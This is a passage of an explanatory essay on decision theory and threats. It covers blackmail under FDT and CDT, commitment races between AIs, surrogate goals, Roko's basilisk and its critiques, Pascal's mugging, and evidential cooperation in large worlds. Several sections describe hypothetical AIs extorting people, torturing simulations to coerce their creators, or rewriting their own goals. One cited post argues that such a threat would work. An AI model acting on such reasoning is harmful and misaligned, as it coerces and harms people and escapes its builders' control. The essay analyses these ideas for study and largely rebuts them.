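Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for real threats. A predictor does not have to model anyone's reasoning. It might go by nationality if, for example, Scots tended to take one box and the English two. FDT would apparently treat that as only a correlation and take both boxes. By the same logic, an FDT agent should pay a blackmailer who picks her victims by nationality, since its decision does not influence her choice. The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this, but MacAskill thinks doing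 so abandons the intuition that made FDT attractive.

There is also no sharp line between these two kinds of predictor. MacAskill imagines gradually making a crude physical process more like a mind, and points out that FDT's advice must suddenly flip at some point. There may also be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. One calculator might put a minus sign before every answer that another shows without one. Whether they compute the same thing depends on what the minus sign means to the people who use them.

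Defenders of FDT respond that CDT gives strange advice too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of an old story, Death has perfectly predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. For $1, the man can buy a truly random coin that gives him a 50% chance of avoiding Death. A CDT agent won't buy it. The agent knows that Death will be waiting wherever it goes, but it compares its options as if Death's location were independent of its choice, so it acts as though it already had at least an even chance of escaping. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) develops the case for FDT.

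According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the debate has reached an impasse, and recognising that the two sides have different aims may resolve it. Critics can agree that it is good to be someone who never pays blackmailers and still think it irrational to refuse once a blackmail letter has come. Someone designing an AI has to choose its policy before any letter arrives, so whether to call the refusal rational matters less to them.

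### When refusing is fatal

One LessWrong contributor, who believed that such reasoning had contributed to real deaths, replaced the incriminating program with a curse. Once the blackmailer activates it, both she and her victim will die unless the victim pays $1,000. The contributor objected that an FDT agent would refuse and die to benefit possible worlds in which the threat never came, even though those worlds are not real and a dead agent gains nothing from them.

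Commenters answered that the policy has to be judged before the threat arrives. An agent that commits to refusing is much less likely to be threatened. It would do even better to make the commitment and then give in if a threat came anyway, but a good predictor would foresee that. On this view, the commitment was worth making even though someone holding the letter may well regret it.

Refusing is the better policy less often than this exchange implies. If the victim values life at $10,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer errs less than once in 10,001 cases. Another commenter remarked that real people might meet predictors who are right 55% or 90% of the time, but never perfect ones. FDT would recommend paying such predictors to save the victim's life. Someone who died refusing a real blackmailer would probably have overestimated the blackmailer's accuracy.

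In another lethal example, refusing is the better policy even though the predictor is less accurate. An emperor likes to watch his bear chase people, so he releases it only on captives he expects to run. He predicts this from their faces with 99% accuracy. If the bear is released, a captive who runs has a 25% chance of escaping, while one who stands still will certainly die. But before the emperor decides, a policy of running carries a 74.25% risk of death, and a policy of standing still only 1%.

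Some readers thought a captive who had sincerely meant to stand still should now conclude that the emperor could not read him. If the emperor's decision never depended on the captive's policy, the captive loses nothing by running. But an agent who always reasoned this way would run every time, and an accurate emperor would predict that. The captive cannot tell whether the emperor is a good predictor who made a rare mistake or a bad one who was guessing.

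### How does a threat differ from an offer?

The refusal rule also assumes that an agent can recognise a threat, which *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* questions. People usually compare their options with a default in which the other party does nothing. They call the proposal blackmail if both options are worse than the default, and trade if both are better. But once someone has made the proposal, the default is no longer available, so it is unclear why it should matter. Yet without that comparison, refraining from blowing up a person's car looks like a gift.

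Doing nothing is not always the right baseline either. If a bystander will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000, many people would call that extortion, even though the child would also drown if the bystander weren't there. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of putting lives at risk, because they disagree about what they owe each other.

One commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* proposed a better baseline for identifying threats: what the other party would do if it thought you did not respond to incentives. Suppose your neighbour asks for $500 not to build a wall that would lower the value of your house by $1,000. If he would gain $200 from the wall, he would build it anyway, so paying him leaves both of you better off. If he would lose $200, he would build it only if he hoped to be paid. His request sounds the same in both cases,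 and whether it is a threat depends on his private reasons.

Let t be the probability that the neighbour really wants the wall. A policy of paying costs $500 either way. A policy of refusing costs $1,000 if he wants the wall and nothing if he doesn't, provided he can predict the refusal. Paying is therefore better when t is above one half. This calculation requires a good guess about what the neighbour would have done, but no separate concept of blackmail.

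That guess gives him a reason to make himself enjoy building walls that annoy people, if he can, because his threat would then become a genuine offer. An AI that tortured simulated people and then offered to stop for a price could use the same trick. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested refusing if the AI had started the torture to extort payment, but accepting if it simply enjoyed torture. Another replied that the AI might have chosen to enjoy torture a billion years earlier so that the later offer would work. The baseline would then have to predate that choice, and nobody has shown how far back it should go.

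### Commitment races

A threatener can also commit to a policy. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a blackmailer who resolves to threaten everyone, whether or not they are likely to pay. One person's refusal would not deter such a blackmailer. Others objected that this resolution is foolish, since threatening people who never pay only costs money. Whether it is foolish depends on how many people pay. If each success brings $1,000 and carrying out each failed threat costs $100, threatening everyone is profitable as long as more than one victim in 11 pays, and those who refuse are harmed because enough others pay.

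In 2019, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a more general problem called the commitment race. When each side can adapt to the other's commitments, each has a reason to commit first. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units. Either can commit to demanding 80 before learning what the other has done.

| | B waits | B commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A commits to 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

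An AI that waits and finds that the other has committed does best to accept 20. Each therefore wants to commit before it has thought much about the other, because knowing more might give it a reason to yield. If neither knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each commits with probability 0.6. Both then get nothing 36% of the time, and each averages 32 instead of the 50 it would get if both waited.

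In acausal bargaining, the advantage depends on whose policy the other agent takes as given, not on who acts first. An AI that exists today may simulate one that will exist in a thousand years and discover that the later AI has a policy of never yielding. Each agent may therefore be tempted to fix its policy while it still understands very little, and a hasty commitment may rule out good deals along with bad ones.

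An agent can defend itself against a threat by not checking whether the opponent is committed to carrying it out. Dai asked why anyone would check an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent could not make one. Someone replied that the opponent might have committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refused to check. Dai then asked why a person who had not checked would believe that. This defence works best against opponents who have to prove their commitments, and less well if the agent can hardly avoid working out what they will do.

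### Bargaining without rewarding threats

If two agents disagree about what is fair, a firm refusal to accept unfair terms can destroy a deal that both want. One alternative is to reject unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose A proposes to keep $6 of $10 and give B $4, but B thinks $5 each is fair. If B accepts with a probability just under 5/6, A averages just under $5, which is less than the fair offer would have earned. An honest disagreement over one dollar would then ruin only about one deal in six. If A tried to keep $9, B would accept less often, with a probability just under 5/9.

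The standard theory of bargaining has a different weakness, which is that a side can gain from a threat it never carries out. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, when money can change hands freely, each side gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of the total gain from making one. If two sides have 100 to divide and would otherwise get nothing, each receives 50. Now suppose that without a deal, A can inflict a loss of 40 on B at a cost of 10 to itself. The gain from agreement rises to 150, so B gets −40 + 75 = 35 and A gets −10 + 75 = 65, which is 15 more than A would get if it had no threat available.

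Threat-resistant bargaining solutions aim to remove this advantage. The simplest way is to calculate the gains from a baseline without deliberate harm, which restores the equal split. The two sides must then agree on what counts as deliberate harm, and they may disagree for the same reasons the neighbours disagreed about the wall.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Other researchers accept that some threats will be made and try to make them less destructive when they fail. In 2018, Tobias Baumann, who researches risks of extreme suffering, described a method in which an AI's owner gives it a surrogate goal. This is a harmless goal, such as preventing the deletion of a worthless digital token, that matters as much to the AI as protecting its owner. Extortionists could then threaten the token instead of the owner. If the AI gives in, the result is the same as if the owner had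 been threatened, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, only the token is lost.

The AI has to respond to threats against the token the same way it responds to threats against the owner. If it gave in more readily to protect the token, it would attract more threats, but if it cared less about the token, extortionists would go back to threatening the owner. Extortionists also have to believe that the AI's concern for the token is real, even though they know why the AI has that concern.

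A surrogate goal that works is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2021 for games that people play through representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the representatives would have played.

The word "safe" matters because simply making conflict less harmful can backfire. In the division of 100 units, suppose the two owners arrange for each to receive 10 instead of nothing if both AIs commit. If the AIs take this into account, committing becomes less risky, and in the new equilibrium each commits with probability 0.75. Each owner then averages 27.5, down from 32. But if the AIs continue to act as though the owners would get nothing when both commit, each still commits with probability 0.6, and each owner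 averages 35.6.

It may be hard to tell whether an AI is following such instructions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore studied promises that players can check afterwards by watching what happened. Players might promise not to use a certain option, as in disarmament, or to settle a dispute by first playing a harmless game whose result determines what they do in the real one. In some of these settings, efficient methods can determine whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but in others the problem is computationally hard.

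Even a perfect safe Pareto improvement would not settle how to divide the 100 units. Each AI would still want to commit to 80, and the one that yielded would still get only 20. The owners would also have to agree on what outcome would replace the clash, since one might prefer a settlement of 15 and 5 to one of 10 and 10. Each could threaten to reject every arrangement except the one they preferred.

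## What does Roko's basilisk argue, and does it work?

Roko's basilisk is an acausal threat in which the threatener doesn't exist yet. A LessWrong contributor called Roko posted the argument on 23 July 2010, nearly six months after Armstrong's boxed AI. It was later named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know the argument from retellings, many of which have changed it.

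### The argument of July 2010

Roko was writing for people who donated money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many of them supported Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they had thought longer and made more moral progress. Roko asked how such an AI would treat its donors. His argument can be set out in six steps:

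1. A benevolent superintelligence may one day exist, and the sooner it exists, the more people it can save. About 150,000 people die every day.
2. Such an AI would harm a few people if this helped many more.
3. It can follow a policy of punishing people who knew about existential risks but gave less than they could.
4. Some of those people can predict this policy today, and the fear of punishment would make them give more.
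5. The AI will therefore adopt the policy and carry it out, even though the donations will by then be in the past.
6. People who have thought about the policy are the best able to predict it, so they are the likeliest targets.

Roko wrote that the AI might punish anyone who had known about the risks and given less than 100% of their disposable income. The least generous half of current donors might end up in a "living hell", while people who had ignored the problem enjoyed the new world. He called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

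He also offered donors a way out, which was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so the donor would win in some branch and keep their side of the bargain. But a $2 ticket raises less than $2 for research on average, so it seems an AI that wanted the money would have little reason to accept it as full payment.

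Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. In the comments, he proposed replacing CEV with a design that could not use threats against people trying to reduce existential risks. When another commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute instead of bringing in donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

Many retellings reverse this. *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article critical of LessWrong, compares the argument to a wager that pushes people to support the AI's development, although it also reports that Roko partly meant to expose a flaw in CEV. On both readings, such an AI would punish people who did not help. They differ on whether people should respond by helping or by building something else.

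If Roko meant to criticize an AI that sacrifices some people to benefit others, he could have used a more familiar example, such as pushing one person in front of a trolley to save five. A LessWrong commenter suggested that he didn't because people who discuss trolleys rarely imagine being the one on the track.

### Where the tortured copies come from

In the passage of Roko's post that states the threat, the victims are donors who live to see the AI arrive, so nobody has to be copied. According to *Roko's basilisk*, the post also described the AI simulating people, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulations. The same article reports that Roko did not use Armstrong's further step, in which the listener may already be a simulation. So the idea of punishing copies may come from Roko, but the idea that the listener might be one of them seems to be an addition.

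Later versions changed the AI as well. Roko's AI was supposed to save humanity, and its targets were donors who had not given enough. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the AI is still benevolent but threatens to clone people and torture the clones. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a choice between helping to create an AI that makes humanity obsolete and risking eternal punishment for not helping.

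Copies extend the threat to people who die before the AI exists. But to copy someone who died decades earlier, the AI would need detailed information about their brain, and most of that information would be gone. Copies can serve as hostages or make someone doubt that they are the original, as in Armstrong's scenario, so the wiki article goes too far in calling the threat meaningless to anyone who doesn't regard a copy as themselves.

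### Alice and Bob

A simple model shows when a later agent could influence an earlier one. Alice must choose whether to leave money for Bob, a program that will run only after she has chosen. Bob's code may make him do something Alice would hate if she leaves nothing. If she has read that code and is certain Bob will run, she has a reason to pay, even though Bob has never sent her a message.

Suppose that Alice loses 10 and Bob gains 10 if she pays him, and that she loses 100 and he loses 1 if he punishes her. Bob can be a program that punishes Alice if she doesn't pay, or one that never punishes. His average result depends on how she responds to each.

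| How Alice behaves | Bob punishes non-payment | Bob never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Bob's code and pays only if he would punish | 10 | 0 |
| Cannot tell, and pays half the time | 4.5 | 5 |
| Cannot tell, and always pays | 10 | 10 |
| Never pays | −1 | 0 |

Only the first Alice gives Bob a reason to be a punisher. The second and third may be very frightened, but their fear doesn't depend on what Bob is really like, so he gets the money without having to punish anyone.

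Alice's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the chance that she pays if Bob is a punisher, and b the chance that she pays if he isn't. Punishing is the better policy for Bob when 10(a − b) is greater than 1 − a. If Alice pays 60% of the time when Bob is a punisher and 50% when he is not, a punishing Bob averages 5.6 and a harmless Bob averages 5. Punishing can therefore be the better policy even if Alice is only slightly able to tell the two apart, especially if Bob loses little by punishing. If a and b are equal, punishing never gains Bob anything, however little he loses by it.

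### What Bob's decision theory has to be

The most obvious objection to Roko's fifth step is that punishment comes too late. By the time Bob exists, Alice has either paid or not. If Bob follows CDT, he sees that punishing her would lower his payoff by 1 and couldn't change what she did. EDT gives the same answer once he knows what she did, because his choice then gives him no further evidence about it. If Alice reads Bob's code and sees that he follows either theory, she will know that he won't punish her, and she will keep her money.

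If Bob follows UDT, he might punish her, for the same reason he would pay in counterfactual mugging. If she could read his code, the policy of punishing would have earned him 10.

Yudkowsky accepted that his own work weakened the obvious objection. In a 2014 Reddit comment, he pointed out that most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are also arguments against that objection. An agent that keeps its side of a bargain after the other side has acted might also carry out a threat that has already failed.

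An AI that started out with CDT might rewrite itself to become better at making deals. One LessWrong commenter argued that this would not produce a basilisk, because the new commitments would cover only deals that began after the rewriting, not anything people did before the AI existed. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post that defends the threat, replies with Newcomb's problem, where the player's decision procedure also determines what the predictor did earlier. The comparison shows how an updateless AI would reason, but it doesn't explain why an AI that began with CDT would start reasoning that way about its own past.

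Alice's decision theory matters too. In the model, a CDT Alice who reads the code of a punishing Bob also pays, since 10 is less than 100, contrary to some retellings that say only believers in TDT have anything to fear. Alice escapes only in the bottom row, where her policy is never to pay and Bob can predict her. As before, this refusal rule fails if Bob settles on punishing without taking her policy into account.

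### Can anyone tell a real threat from a bluff?

Roko's fourth step requires real people to be in the position of the Alice who can read code. Yudkowsky's main reply in 2014 was that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. An AI would prefer people to believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out, so to rule out a bluff, a person would need to know very well how the AI makes decisions.

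This objection doesn't depend on the AI's decision theory. A CDT or EDT AI would not punish in any case, and an updateless AI would punish only if people's predictions depended on its real policy. Someone who fears the basilisk after reading a forum post would have read the same post whether the eventual AI turned out to be vengeful or harmless, so a and b are equal in the model.

A worried LessWrong user doubted that a person would need such a detailed picture of the AI. Yudkowsky had suggested that it could be rational to cooperate with a paperclip-making AI in another universe, which no human could model closely either. If a rough picture is enough for trade, the user asked, why is it not enough for blackmail? The model partly supports this worry, since a small difference between a and b can make punishment worthwhile. But a vague picture has to be accurate in the relevant respect. It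 must make people more likely to pay if the AI really would punish them than if it would not. (The same requirement applies to acausal trade, so the user's comparison may count against trade as much as it counts for blackmail.)

Another user recalled someone asking whether a superintelligence could push the chance of punishment below one in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, had answered "Flatly: yes," reasoning that the AI would know that humans had no way of checking. His answer is an opinion about how well a superintelligence would understand us, but the weaker claim, that a punisher needs victims who can recognise it, follows from the payoffs.

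### Would the threat get the AI built sooner?

Even if people could predict the punishment, it might not have the effect that Roko's fourth step requires. The commenter who mentioned pitchforks raised a serious objection, because a threat that persuades ten people to donate and a hundred to campaign against the project would delay the AI. Roko himself responded to the threat by arguing for a different AI.

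People who want to build a superintelligence also choose what to build, and they have a strong bargaining position with an AI that cannot exist without them. Yudkowsky said that if he had ever expected a design to torture people who hadn't helped, "then I would just build a different AI instead". One LessWrong commenter joked that anyone who gave in had been cheated in the negotiation, and should have threatened to build a paperclip maximiser unless the AI promised them a vast reward.

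Builders could deliberately make an AI that punishes people who refused to help. Its victims would have good reason to predict the punishment from the design or from what the builders said about it. But this would be an ordinary threat made by the builders, who exist now and can communicate. It wouldn't show that a benevolent AI would arrive at the policy by itself.

### Would a benevolent AI torture anyone?

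Roko's second step treats benevolence as a calculation in which enough lives saved can outweigh any amount of torture. Yudkowsky denied that a friendly AI would reason this way. He put the probability of one torturing people for not helping it at about zero, because torture and blackmail go against the human values it is supposed to preserve.

This objection concerns the AI's values, so it holds whatever decision theory the AI follows. But it assumes that the builders succeed in giving the AI those values. Roko could answer that a strict utilitarian would torture one person to save thousands, and that he was warning against such AIs. Even a utilitarian AI, though, would have reason to torture only if doing so saved people. The torture saves nobody if people cannot tell an AI that would carry out the threat from one that is bluffing.

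One commenter accepted a milder version in which a future AI rewards people who helped, perhaps with a universal income of $2 million instead of $1 million. This fits better with benevolence than punishment does. Rewarding people afterward would bring the AI no more help than punishing them, but an AI that shared human ideas of gratitude might do it anyway.

### A basilisk that is not benevolent

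*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* avoids the question of benevolence by leaving it out of the story. Its basilisk is a superintelligence with some goal, which it can achieve in more possible worlds if it exists in more of them. It looks for people who considered helping but didn't. It might scan old internet records for them, simulate average human minds having the same thoughts, or simulate whole classes of people and aliens who could have been in that position, and it then tortures the simulations.

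The post answers several objections, including that torture would waste resources. It suggests that the AI could waste less by torturing in only a small, randomly chosen share of the universes where it exists. In the model, this is like lowering Bob's cost from 1 to 0.001. The lower cost helps if Alice can tell what he will do, but if she can't, he still does best by spending nothing.

Another objection is that friendly superintelligences elsewhere might punish a torturer. If the basilisk expected to lose even a millionth of the space it could reach to one of them, its threats would have to gain it at least that much to be worthwhile. The post describes a larger gain as plausible, and adds that unfriendly AIs might outnumber friendly ones, or that all of them might be too far apart to meet. Superintelligences might also share a norm against extortion, but the post raises the concern that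 this norm may protect only minds clever enough to take part in these bargains, which would leave humans out.

As evidence that the threat works, the post cites the many people whom the idea disturbs, some of whom seem likely to act on it. Their distress shows that people can believe in the basilisk, but not that they would have been less disturbed if no future AI were going to punish anyone. Unless actual punishment makes that difference, the AI gains nothing by punishing. The post also puts the burden of proof on those who say the basilisk will not torture people, because the possible harm is so great, which makes the argument much more like a wager.

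### Comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should live as if God exists, because they gain heaven if he does and lose only some time and pleasure if he doesn't. The basilisk argument has a similar structure, with donations in place of worship and torture in place of hell. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler examined the resemblance as a case of "implicit religion", in which people's commitments take a religious form.

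Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists four standard objections to Pascal, and they don't all apply equally well to the basilisk:

- **People cannot make themselves believe something because it would pay.** The basilisk wants money or work, which people can give without believing anything.
- **It is wrong to believe in God for the sake of a reward.** It would be at least as objectionable to help create a torturer in order to be spared.
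- **Infinite rewards make no sense in a calculation.** An AI with finite resources can inflict only finite punishment, so the basilisk can do without infinities.
- **There are many possible gods, and one might punish worship of another.** There are likewise many possible AIs.

The last objection is a serious problem for the basilisk. A second AI might torture everyone who had helped the first. Suppose helping costs a person $10,000, and they would pay $10,000,000 to avoid the punishment. Roko later put the odds of serious harm from such ideas at something like 1 in 500. At those odds, helping prevents an average loss of $20,000, so it seems worthwhile. But if there is also a 0.15% chance of an AI that punishes helpers, helping creates an average loss of $15,000. That leaves a benefit of $5,000, which is less than the $10,000 cost of helping.

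This objection works even if the two chances are unequal, as long as they are close enough, or uncertain enough, that nobody can say whether helping reduces the danger. Defenders of the basilisk reply that the simple version is more likely because more people have thought of it, but an idea's fame on the internet has little to do with which AI people eventually build. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that rival AIs could coordinate their demands acausally, but a human would still not know what the AIs had agreed to demand.

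A finite version of the wager is known as Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2009. A stranger threatens an astronomical harm unless the victim hands over something small, and the victim calculates that even a tiny chance of the harm outweighs the loss. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives an example in which someone tells a paperclip-making AI that they control the universe and will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it pays. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real could be enough to make the AI pay. The paper suggests that the AI might change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

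Many LessWrong users dismiss the basilisk as another Pascal's mugging. Its defenders answer that the probabilities are not comparable, since many experts expect superintelligence to be built, perhaps within decades. A superintelligence is indeed far more plausible than a stranger who controls the universe. But defenders also need to show why it would punish people for failing to help, since most possible superintelligences would not.

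The comparison with Pascal also leaves out the basilisk's reason for punishing people. The basilisk punishes them only because it expects the prospect of punishment to influence them. If they would ignore the threat, a basilisk that can predict this has no reason to punish them, so refusing can reduce the danger. Refusing Pascal's wager has no such effect, because whether Pascal's God has a hell doesn't depend on how many people the wager will persuade.

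### A version without blackmail

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* asks whether the argument survives if nobody is making a threat. It assumes that a computer could produce experiences like ours, so any of us might be simulated. It then imagines a person wondering whether to do everything possible to create observers who face this same question and will suffer horribly if they answer no. Because the person might already be one of those observers, yes seems the safer answer.

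A policy of ignoring blackmail doesn't help here, because there is no blackmailer to discourage, but other replies still apply. If everyone who asks the question answers no, none of them creates the suffering observers, whereas answering yes commits a person to creating them. Someone else might have created them for an unrelated reason, but then the person has no grounds for thinking that the simulator punishes those who answer no rather than those who answer yes.

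### Formal treatments

Formal work on the basilisk itself is scarce. In the simplest game-theoretic versions, a person chooses whether to help by weighing the sacrifice involved against the probability that the AI will exist and the size of its rewards and punishments. These models assume that the AI will punish people who don't help, so they can only restate the wager. To test Roko's argument, a model has to treat punishment as the AI's choice, as the model with Alice and Bob does.

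Nobody has formally shown that agents who follow TDT or UDT would give in to this kind of blackmail, or under what conditions they might. If they would, many supporters of these theories would see that as a reason to revise the theories. The program games don't settle the question, because their players can read each other's code.

A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposed investigating the question without waiting for a superintelligence, by trying to write a program that reasons its way into believing it is being blackmailed acausally. For the test to be fair, the program would have to work out for itself that punishing it was the other agent's best policy, rather than being told by the programmer that a punisher exists.

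## Would distant superintelligences trade with each other?

Two superintelligences that meet can agree on a value handshake and watch each other carry it out. But the universe may extend far beyond the part we can observe, perhaps infinitely, in which case most superintelligences would be too far apart to exchange signals.

Distant superintelligences could have something to offer each other if each cares about places it cannot reach. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Scott Alexander imagines two superintelligences in different universes, one that wants to protect all sentient beings and another that wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker spares a small civilisation in its universe, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star in its own universe into paperclips.

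LessWrong's entry *Acausal Trade* argues that it is not odd to care about events one can never witness, since people already care about strangers in faraway countries and even about the suffering of people who died long ago. One reader doubted how much of this concern would remain without the social rewards for expressing it. Whether an AI would care depends on its goal. An AI that wanted only to keep itself running would have no use for acausal trade, but one that wanted paperclips would probably want them everywhere.

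The traders may have no direct evidence of each other. Each would have to infer from physics, biology and economics whether others exist, what they value and how they make decisions. Their decision-making matters because a partner that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would give nothing.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposed a kind of cooperation that requires less detailed knowledge. Other writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It applies Hofstadter's superrationality to the whole universe, with each agent treating its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose.

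Oesterheld's example is an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to it, or build a happy and artistic society, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover may live in a world full of art and suffering. If the two think alike, the first agent's choice to build the society is evidence that the second will relieve the suffering in its own world.

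How alike do two civilisations need to be to trade? Suppose each can either make 10 units of what it values, or compromise and make 4 units of that and 8 of what the other values. Each cares about the total of what it values across both places. The table gives the row civilisation's total first.

| | Other compromises | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromise** | 12, 12 | 4, 18 |
| **Do not compromise** | 18, 4 | 10, 10 |

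This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a CDT civilisation never compromises because it loses 6 units by doing so, whatever the other does. For a civilisation that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), let p be the chance that the other compromises if it compromises itself, and s the chance if it doesn't. Its expected payoff is 4 + 8p if it compromises and 10 + 8s if it doesn't. An EDT civilisation should therefore compromise only if doing so raises the chance that the other does by more than 75 percentage points.

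Exact copies would meet that condition, but they usually want the same things and so have little to trade. Two civilisations with different histories and values are unlikely to be so closely linked.

### Strength in numbers

Oesterheld answers that even a weak link is enough if there are enough civilisations. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. The argument still holds if 99.99% of agents have never considered the idea, as long as enough others have.

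In the example, suppose a billion civilisations value A and a billion value B. One A civilisation compromises and gives up 6 units of A. If this makes every other civilisation one percentage point more likely to compromise, about 10 million more civilisations of each kind will do so. The B civilisations make 8 units of A each, which adds 80 million, and the A civilisations each make 6 fewer, which subtracts 60 million. The net gain is about 20 million units of A.

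The 75% threshold now applies to a ratio. Compromise is worthwhile only if the choice is more than 75% as strong as evidence about civilisations with different values as it is about those with the same values. If compromising made other A civilisations 1 percentage point more likely to compromise but B civilisations only half a point, the change among B civilisations would add 40 million units and the change among A civilisations would subtract 60 million.

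Oesterheld doubts the objection that agents might be correlated only with near-copies of themselves, because an agent can combine a given decision theory with almost any values. This makes some correlation between agents with different values plausible, but it does not show that the correlation is strong enough to justify the terms of a proposed trade.

Another objection is that some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld replies that such agents are probably rare, and that mathematics limits how negatively correlated the members of a large group can be with each other. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

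Under ECL, a civilisation may have reason to help another that can never help it, which would be strange in ordinary trade. This is because its choice is also evidence about what a third civilisation chooses, and the third may be able to help the first, though the first cannot help it in return.

Knowing more about one's partners can also ruin the deal. Oesterheld imagines a game in which each of twenty people either gives $2 to every other player or takes $5. An almost flawless predictor tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will take the $5. The player's own choice now provides hardly any evidence about the others, so a player who follows evidential decision theory takes the money too. If everyone hears such a prediction and reacts this way, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would have received if all had given. Oesterheld therefore favours updateless reasoning, in which players follow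 the policy that looked best before they heard the prediction. Alexander's two players, by contrast, rely on checking what the other has decided.

Oesterheld drew practical conclusions for people as well as AIs. He recommended promoting cooperation and moral pluralism, and making sure that future superintelligences reason correctly about decision theory. Campaigning for one's own values may achieve less than it seems, because it is evidence that others elsewhere are campaigning for theirs. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the work on ECL, but according to the center's *Overview*, the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

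### Which compromise?

The civilisations in the example have one obvious compromise because their situations are identical. To illustrate the more usual case, Oesterheld describes three people who own cakes and can send each other pieces but cannot talk. All three would gain from the following exchange.

| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
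| **Player 1** | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| **Player 2** | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| **Player 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

Infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. Even if the players think in exactly the same way, a player who sends a strawberry cake cannot easily infer from that choice what cakes they will receive.

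Oesterheld suggested that all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that they must do this to reach an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The participants still have to choose the weights, and Treutlein warns that merely converting all the goals to a common scale could leave some agents worse off than they would be without a deal. An alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Treutlein thinks it could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it.

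In the model, each civilisation also assigns probabilities to the values and circumstances that a distant civilisation might have. When there are very many civilisations, the output of any single one hardly affects the total. Those who value A therefore benefit from a compromise if they expect to gain more when other civilisations compromise than they lose when civilisations like their own do.

Suppose the A civilisations in the example believe that a share x of all civilisations value A, and that their own choices are equally good evidence about everyone else's. Compromising is better for them if 8(1 − x) > 6x, that is, if x is below about 57%. But each kind of civilisation may treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. If both kinds estimate their own share at 60%, neither compromises, even if the two kinds are equally common and both would have gained.

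Treutlein describes stable outcomes using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents' choices may be correlated, and each agent does as well as it can given what its choice implies about the others' choices. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. Treutlein proves that, in this model, any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium without making anyone worse off is also a dependency equilibrium. Like Tennenholtz's theorem about programs, this result shows that many deals are possible but doesn't determine which one the agents would make.

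A subgroup may also do better by leaving the general compromise and making a smaller one. Treutlein shows that this can happen even with the Nash solution. Two agents' cooperation can harm a third so much that it would have preferred no cooperation at all. Whether any compromise is stable then depends on how the remaining agents would respond to those who leave.

### Practical obstacles

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the boxed AI thought experiment, examined acausal trade in 2017 and concluded that most of the difficulties were practical. Agents with some combinations of goals can trade much more easily than others. In *Acausal trade*, a post from his series on the subject, one agent likes staples and another likes green things, and both can make green staples with almost no loss to their own goals. An agent that wants more green and one that wants less can only offer to hold back in pursuing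 their goals.

Whether an agent can benefit from trade also depends on what it wants to increase. If it wants as many staples as possible, anyone can help by making more. If it cares about the average quality of something, extra copies may lower that average. An agent that wants a large network in which every member knows every other member's name would gain nothing from a second network in another universe, because its members could not know anyone in the first.

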